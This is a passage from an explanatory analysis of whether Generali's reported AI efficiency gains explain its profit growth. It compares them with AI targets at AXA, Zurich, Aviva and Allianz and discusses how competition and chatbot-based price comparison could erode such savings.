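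Motor prices are the obvious candidate. Terzariol said in March that the cost of claims per motor policy had risen by 1.6% in 2025, and that average premiums would rise by 4–5% in 2026, a smaller rise than in 2025. If premiums rose by 5% in 2025 and claims had previously taken 65% of motor revenue, the loss ratio would have fallen to 65 × 1.016 / 1.05, or 62.9%. Motor is about a third of the property and casualty business, so those 2.1 points would be worth around €250 million a year.

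A price rise also takes time to reach the accounts. If a driver renews a yearly policy at a higher price in October 2025, that policy still adds to revenue in September 2026. Part of the improvement in early 2026 therefore came from decisions Generali made in 2025.

This source of profit is shrinking. In May, Marco Sesana, then general manager, said that premiums and claims costs were rising at about the same rate. If ordinary claims keep falling relative to revenue after the earlier price rises have taken full effect, better underwriting and claims handling will become a more likely explanation. AI would be only one part of that. Generali has also been "pruning" (dropping or repricing unprofitable customers), which an insurer can do without AI.

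### What else lifted profit above the plan?

Generali expects earnings per share to grow by more than 14% a year from 2024 to 2026, against a target of 8–10%. The growth in its operating result came from different places in the two years:

| Change from a year earlier, € million | 2025 | First nine months of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Life | +172 | +229 |
| Property and casualty: insurance | +637 | +6 |
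| Property and casualty: investments | −26 | +117 |
| Asset and wealth management | +18 | +196 |
| Head office, smaller businesses and adjustments | −92 | −43 |
| Whole group | +709 | +505 |

The figures for 2026 are approximate because they come from rounded growth rates. Even so, property and casualty insurance, which uses the underwriting and claims tools, added almost nothing to growth in 2026. AI may have prevented a fall, given the catastrophe losses, but it can't be the main reason profit rose.

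In life insurance, the release of expected profit from existing policies rose by €247 million in 2025, according to Generali. More profitable new policies also add to profit, but slowly. The margin on new business rose from 5.41% in 2024 to 5.66% in 2025.

Generali is replacing old bonds with new ones that pay more. In August 2026, Borean said that maturing investments in the main property and casualty portfolio had been earning 2.37%, while new ones were earning 4.01%. Every €100 million reinvested at those rates adds €1.64 million a year to profit.

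**Asset and wealth management.** Banca Generali's operating result rose by 34.4% to €557 million in the first nine months of 2026, Teleborsa reported. That is an increase of about €143 million, part of which came from performance fees. The bank earns these fees when its customers' investments do well, and may not earn them again the next year.

Generali's catastrophe losses fell by €609 million in 2025, but it also released less money from reserves for old claims. Borean put the combined effect on that year's profit at about €100 million.

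Borean told analysts in March that integrating Liberty Seguros, a Spanish company, added at least one percentage point a year to growth in earnings per share.

**Share buybacks.** Borean said buybacks add about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth in earnings per share. The 2025 accounts are consistent with that: adjusted profit rose by 14.5% and adjusted earnings per share by 16.2%, a gap of 1.7 points. In the first nine months of 2026, they rose by 12.0% and 12.4%, a gap of only 0.4 points.

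Liberty and the buybacks explain why earnings per share are growing, but they only weakly explain why Generali is beating its plan. Generali had already counted on Liberty when it set the 8–10% range, and it announced the buybacks with the plan.

The same reasoning applies to AI. If the profit forecast already included the original target of around €300 million in efficiency gains, only the additional €50 million or more can help explain profit above that forecast. At an assumed 30% tax rate, €50 million is €35 million after tax. Growing by 14% a year for two years, instead of 10%, adds roughly €340 million to profit, so the extra AI gain would cover about a tenth of that. It could cover somewhat more if the original €300 million is arriving earlier than Generali had assumed.

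In November, chief executive Philippe Donnet attributed rising profitability to "technical excellence" and the strength of the life, property and casualty, and asset management businesses, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. He mentioned AI separately, saying it was improving productivity and the group's technical skills.

### What would count as proof?

A saving from AI is the difference between Generali's actual costs and what they would have been without AI. The accounts record only the actual costs, so any figure for the saving is partly an estimate.

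Suppose an insurer introduces a claims agent in one country and leaves a similar country as it is. Each handles 500,000 claims a year.

| Invented example | Country with AI | Country without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handling cost per claim before | €100 | €100 |
| Handling cost per claim after | €85 | €95 |
| Fall | €15 | €5 |

Comparing before and after in the first country gives a saving of €15 per claim, or €7.5 million. But costs also fell by €5 per claim in the country without AI, perhaps because both countries had simplified their forms. The effect of AI is therefore nearer €10 per claim, or €5 million. If the software costs €2 million a year to run, the insurer gains €3 million, less than half the first estimate.

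A sound estimate needs the four things in the table below. Generali has disclosed parts of some of them.

| Requirement | What Generali has disclosed |
| --- | --- |
| A baseline | The GEX ratio for 2024, but no starting date or starting costs for the €200 million |
| A comparison group, or a rollout in stages | The regions where it is testing claims agents, but no results from them or from similar countries without the agents |
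| Costs subtracted | Its total technology investment, but neither AI's share nor whether the €200 million is before or after running costs |
| An outside check | Audited yearly accounts, which do not show the AI benefit separately |

The Investor Day presentations may contain more than the press reported. In May, Sesana promised analysts a "full deep dive on AI" by the end of the year.

Generali is already introducing its AI tools country by country, so the countries still waiting could serve as a comparison group until the rollout is complete. Ideally, Generali would choose the order at random. If it starts with the countries that have the best data and the keenest managers, as most companies would, the early results will probably look better than the later ones.

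The pilots in Spain and Portugal show how hard it can be to isolate AI's effect on costs. Storm Kristin hit the peninsula early in 2026, and Portugal accounted for almost 70% of the group's gross catastrophe losses in the first quarter. Thousands of similar storm claims can lower the average cost of handling a claim, or raise it if they overwhelm the department. Generali was also integrating Liberty Seguros in both countries. A simple comparison of costs before and after the pilots would combine the effects of AI, the storm and the integration.

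An outside auditor could also check the AI benefit by inspecting staff numbers, supplier invoices and the method of calculation, and by making sure that no saving is counted twice. The auditor could not confirm what would have happened without AI. The call transcripts in which management discusses AI do not provide this assurance, and the one for August 2026 carries a notice that it "is not audited".

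### The case for trusting the figure

Generali has much of the data that outsiders lack. A claims manager knows how many files each handler closed before and after a tool was introduced, and the payroll department knows how many handlers there are. These figures can reveal a saving in an office of 50 people that would be too small to see in €8 billion of profit.

The amount is also believable. General expenses in property and casualty insurance were about €4.9 billion in 2025, and €200 million is 4% of that. The benefit may also include lower claims payments, better pricing and savings in life insurance, so Generali may need to cut these expenses by much less than 4%.

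A rough estimate from the GEX ratio puts the efficiency gain at about €100 million over the year to early 2026. This is consistent with an AI benefit that grows evenly to €200 million by the end of 2026. Both amounts rest on assumptions, and they would match only if AI accounted for nearly all of the efficiency gain. Still, the €200 million figure would be much harder to believe if general expenses had risen as fast as revenue.

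An accounting change has made Generali's progress look slower than it was. Borean said in March that from 2026 the operating result would include about €80 million of costs that Generali had previously left out. This lowers the 2026 result by that amount, regardless of how well the business or its AI is doing.

The timing also supports the €200 million figure. Generali published it six weeks before the end of the year, so most of the tools behind it must already have been in use. A listed company also takes a legal risk if it misleads investors about its profits, and "contribution to the operating result" is a more precise claim than the "efficiency gains" Generali cited in March.

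These are good reasons to believe that Generali has calculated a figure of this size in good faith, but they are weaker evidence that its method is sound. The teams that introduce a tool often help to estimate what it saves, and they have an incentive to credit AI with gains that came from tidier data or a simpler form. The total can also include a lower wage bill in a department that would have shrunk anyway as people retired. Even honest teams can make these errors, which inflate the figure.

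## What do other insurers report, and who will keep the savings?

The French insurer AXA has published a figure of €500–700 million a year before tax by 2029, the closest to Generali's. Recent figures from Zurich, Aviva and Allianz measure time, capacity, cover or cost, so nobody can rank them against Generali's. Insurers may lose some of their savings if competition pushes prices down.

### AXA's €500–700 million

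AXA announced its target in September 2026 as part of its 2027–2029 plan. Rosanes (2026), in *AXA tells brokers where it will and won't compete*, reported that the group would introduce AI across the business, including underwriting and pricing. La Télé's news agency report *Axa vise 700 millions d'euros de profit grâce à l'IA* (2026) describes the gains as recurring, meaning AXA expects them every year.

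| | Generali | AXA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected yearly gain from AI | More than €350 million | €500–700 million |
| Year | 2027 | 2029 |
| Description | Efficiency gains | Recurring benefits before tax |
| Profit in 2025 | €8.0 billion (operating result, before tax) | €8.4 billion (underlying earnings, after tax) |
| Gain as a share of that profit, on the same tax basis | 4.4% | About 4.5–6.3% |
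| Gain per employee | About €4,000 | About €3,200–4,500 |

AXA's profit and staff numbers come from AXA (2026). The table's percentages compare AXA's gain after tax with its after-tax profit of €8.4 billion. At an assumed tax rate of 25%, AXA would keep €375–525 million of the €500–700 million pre-tax gain. Using the pre-tax gain instead would give 6–8%.

Relative to its profit, Generali therefore expects about as much as the low end of AXA's range, and expects it two years sooner. The similarity makes both figures only slightly more believable, because both are forecasts and AXA set its target six months after Generali published its own.

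AI is a large part of AXA's plan. The company's finance chief, Alban de Mailly Nesle, wants profit to exceed €10 billion by the end of the plan, La Télé reported. If he is using the same measure as the €8.4 billion for 2025, profit has to rise by at least €1.6 billion, and AI could supply between a quarter and a third of that minimum.

That assumes the whole gain is new. When AXA presented its 2025 results, it said AI and automation were already beginning to make the group more efficient, according to Insurance Business' *AXA records strong growth in full-year financials*. If the 2029 figure includes those earlier gains, AI will add less to growth.

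### What the other insurers' figures measure

In business insurance, the Swiss insurer Zurich reports that its UK underwriting software cut processing times by 78% in less than two years (O'Hanlon, 2026, *Zurich cuts commercial underwriting time by 78% with AI*). It also reports that it can handle 43% more submissions (brokers' requests for cover) and that its conversion rate, the share of submissions that become policies, has improved by 17% (Hughes, 2026, *Zurich uses AI to boost submission capacity by 43%*).

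A 78% cut in processing time and a 43% rise in capacity can both be true, because processing is only part of an underwriter's job. Suppose an underwriter used to spend 100 minutes on each submission, 39 of them on processing. A 78% cut saves about 30 minutes, while the other 61 minutes, spent on judging the risk and talking to the broker, stay the same. Each submission now takes about 70 minutes, so the underwriter can handle 43% more of them. This is only an illustration, as the two figures may cover different teams.

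The 17% could be a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. If Zurich used to sell a policy on 25% of submissions, the first would take that to about 29% and the second to 42%. Extra sales also don't guarantee extra profit, because an insurer can win business by charging too little as well as by replying first. Zurich does seem to reply faster. Ericson Chan, its group chief information and digital officer, told a London conference in November 2026 that brokers would wait hours instead of days (Hughes, 2026, *Zurich uses AI to cut broker response times from days to hours*). The loss ratio on the additional policies would eventually show whether their prices were high enough.

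The British insurer Aviva said it had used AI to find around £800 million of underinsurance (O'Hanlon, 2026, *Aviva uses AI to identify £800m in underinsurance*). Customers are underinsured when their cover is too small to replace what they own, so the £800 million is presumably the missing cover, not profit. If all of those customers bought the missing cover at an assumed price of £2 a year per £1,000, Aviva would collect £1.6 million a year in premiums. At a 7% margin, its yearly profit would be about £112,000. The customers might gain more, because they would avoid a shortfall after a fire.

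The German investor-news article *Allianz-Aktie* (2026) put the cost of Allianz's restructuring for AI at €643 million. Another, *KI-Kosten dämpfen Gewinn* (2026), reported in August that the restructuring had reduced net profit in a quarter when operating profit reached a record. Allianz would need to gain about €214 million a year to recover the cost in three years.

### Do faster tasks produce better results?

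Some independent evidence comes from software development, one of the two areas Generali named as most promising. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

A likely reason is that writing code is only one step. Someone also has to decide what to build, review the changes, test them and release the product. If those steps take as long as before, finished code has to wait. Customers may also have no use for more software, which would help explain the downloads.

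A 30% rise in releases is still a large gain, and counting releases is an imperfect measure because some contain much more than others. The finding on downloads may matter less to an insurer, which can require its own staff to use a new system. But Generali should not expect savings in proportion to the amount of code it writes. Generali Core Tech, its software unit, may program twice as fast, but the group saves most when a country moves to the shared platform and switches off its old system. That switch may have to wait until old policies are moved and staff are trained, even if the programmers finish sooner.

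Claims work has similar queues. Suppose an insurer pays €40 a day for a replacement car until a customer's own car is repaired. If AI approves the repair two days sooner and the garage starts at once, the insurer saves €80, probably more than it saves on the handler's time. If the garage can't start any earlier, the faster approval saves nothing on the replacement car. An insurer that measured only approval times would report the same improvement in both cases.

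Some people in the industry are wary of time savings for this reason. *'Saving time is not our ROI'* (Lucas, 2026) describes how managers of digital projects at US insurers measure return on investment (ROI). According to Lucas, measuring what automation delivers takes a discipline most organisations haven't yet built. *Are insurers cutting jobs before AI proves its value?* (Snape, 2026) found in July that job cuts at insurers were intensifying. It was unclear whether the technology these cuts helped to pay for was producing the results companies expected.

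Cutting staff lowers an insurer's wage bill even if the technology works less well than expected. But if the remaining staff can't keep up, the insurer may lose those savings through slow service and poorly checked claims.

### How competition divides a saving

On the invented €100 motor policy used earlier, the insurer spends €93 and earns €7 from the insurance. Suppose €7 is about the lowest profit investors will accept, and AI saves every insurer in the market €4 per policy.

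| Invented example, per policy | Cost | Price | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | €93 | €100 | €7 |
| Every insurer saves €4, before prices change | €89 | €100 | €11 |
| Every insurer saves €4, after prices fall | €89 | €96 | €7 |

At a profit of €11 per policy, each insurer has a reason to undercut the others. One with 100,000 customers earns €1.1 million. If it lowers its price from €100 to €98, it earns €9 per policy and needs about 122,000 customers to make the same total. If it attracts more than that, its total profit rises. Its rivals lose customers until they cut their prices too, and the process can continue until the price reaches €96 and customers receive the whole €4 saving.

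An insurer without AI would still spend €93 and earn only €3 at the new price. AI can therefore be worth buying even if customers get all of the saving, because without it the insurer's profit would fall.

An insurer can keep part of the saving if its rivals save less. If it saves €4 per policy and they save €1, competition lowers the price to €99. The rivals earn €7 per policy again, and it earns €10. On 100,000 policies, the extra €3 is worth €300,000 a year as long as the lead lasts.

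An insurer that gains a lead from an outside supplier's software may soon lose it, because the supplier can sell the same product to competitors. The supplier can also raise its price once insurers depend on the software, and so take some of the saving. An insurer's own claims records are harder to copy. A company with millions of past repair bills from one country may detect overcharging there better than a newcomer with the same software.

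Customer loyalty can also help insurers keep the savings, even when they all have the same technology. Suppose the cut from €100 to €98 attracts only 5% more customers. The insurer would earn €945,000 with the cut and €1.1 million without it, so it has no reason to lower its price. Its rivals face the same choice, so all of them may keep the saving.

A small reduction in prices would be enough to cancel Generali's gain. The €350 million it hopes for in 2027 equals about 1% of its property and casualty revenue, so it would lose about as much if competition made those prices 1% lower than they would otherwise have been. Customers might not notice, because a motor premium that would have risen by 4.5% could rise by 3.5% instead. Generali could still truthfully report €350 million of efficiency gains, although its profit would be no higher.

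AXA's plan suggests some pressure of this kind. Rosanes reported that the group expects to win market share in retail property and casualty insurance and among small and medium-sized businesses. These customers bring Generali most of its business. AXA also wants 100 million customers by 2029, up from 92 million now. It may attract them with better service or new products, but lower costs would also let it compete on price.

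Savings are currently harder to keep in insurance for large companies. AXA XL, the division that serves them, plans to put margin ahead of market share while prices weaken. In property catastrophe reinsurance, which insurers buy to protect themselves against disasters, a price index from the broker Guy Carpenter fell 16% during the 2026 renewals. Rosanes attributed the fall to record amounts of capital and to competition, not to AI. A similar fall in the price of company insurance would far outweigh an AI saving of a few percent. But Generali also buys reinsurance, so cheaper reinsurance lowers some of its costs.

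### Could chatbots turn insurance into price comparison?

On Generali's results call in March 2026, an analyst at the bank UBS asked whether chatbots could turn European insurance sales into something like price comparison websites. On these sites, a customer fills in one form and sees quotes from many insurers, usually with the cheapest at the top. This is a common way to buy motor insurance in Britain, but Generali relies much more on agents.

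A chatbot could make switching easier still. The customer could upload last year's policy and ask for the same cover for less. The chatbot could ask for any missing details, request quotes and explain how the offers differ. It could do this again before every renewal. Someone who wouldn't spend an evening on forms to save €20 might do it if it took two minutes. Price cuts would then attract more customers, and insurers would find it harder to keep what they save with AI.

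Chatbots could also change the cost of selling. Selling the €100 policy costs €20. If a rival instead paid a chatbot company €8 per sale, it could charge €88 and earn the same profit. Generali's agents would then have to offer the customer something worth the extra €12 a year. Generali spent about €7.8 billion on selling in its property and casualty business in 2025, more than 20 times its AI ambition for 2027. A change in how Europeans buy insurance could therefore affect its profit more than all the efficiency gains it has forecast.

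Generali replied that agents would remain central and that AI would make them more productive. Agents plausibly will remain central for customers with complicated needs. A family that asks a chatbot for the cheapest home policy may discover after a flood that it has no flood cover, while a good agent would have asked whether the home was near a river. An agent can also help with a claim, and some customers will trust a person they know more than a program. But a chatbot can also ask about flood risk, and it can answer questions at any hour. The agent's advantage is smallest for standard motor cover, which customers have to buy and can compare fairly easily.

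Higher productivity may also benefit the agents more than Generali. If an agent earns €20 for renewing a policy, the commission is the same whether the work takes an hour or 20 minutes. Generali gains only if the agent uses the time saved to sell more or keep more customers, or if it can negotiate a lower commission. So far its selling costs have risen faster than its revenue.

The evidence since March is mixed. According to *Aviva expands ChatGPT insurance app* (Hughes, 2026), Aviva became the first major UK insurer with an app inside ChatGPT and two months later, in June, extended it to life insurance. This shows that a large insurer is willing to sell through a chatbot. But one company's app presumably offers only that company's policies, so it resembles the insurer's website more than a comparison service. Comparison would become easy if many insurers offered such apps and ChatGPT could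 request quotes from all of them at once. Generali could refuse to take part, but customers who shop that way would not see its prices.

AXA, which also has a large network of agents, appears to be preparing for both possibilities. La Télé lists direct insurance, sold alongside the agents, among the priorities of AXA's new plan. Zurich's experience supports Generali's view more strongly. Chan said AI was giving underwriters more time to work with brokers and customers, which suggests AI can strengthen sales through intermediaries, at least in business insurance.

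None of this shows how many people will let a chatbot choose their insurer. British customers were already used to comparing prices online, so even strong sales through Aviva's app would be limited evidence of how customers in Italy or Germany will behave. A better early sign would be a larger share of Generali's motor customers leaving at renewal, since standard motor policies are easiest for a chatbot to compare.
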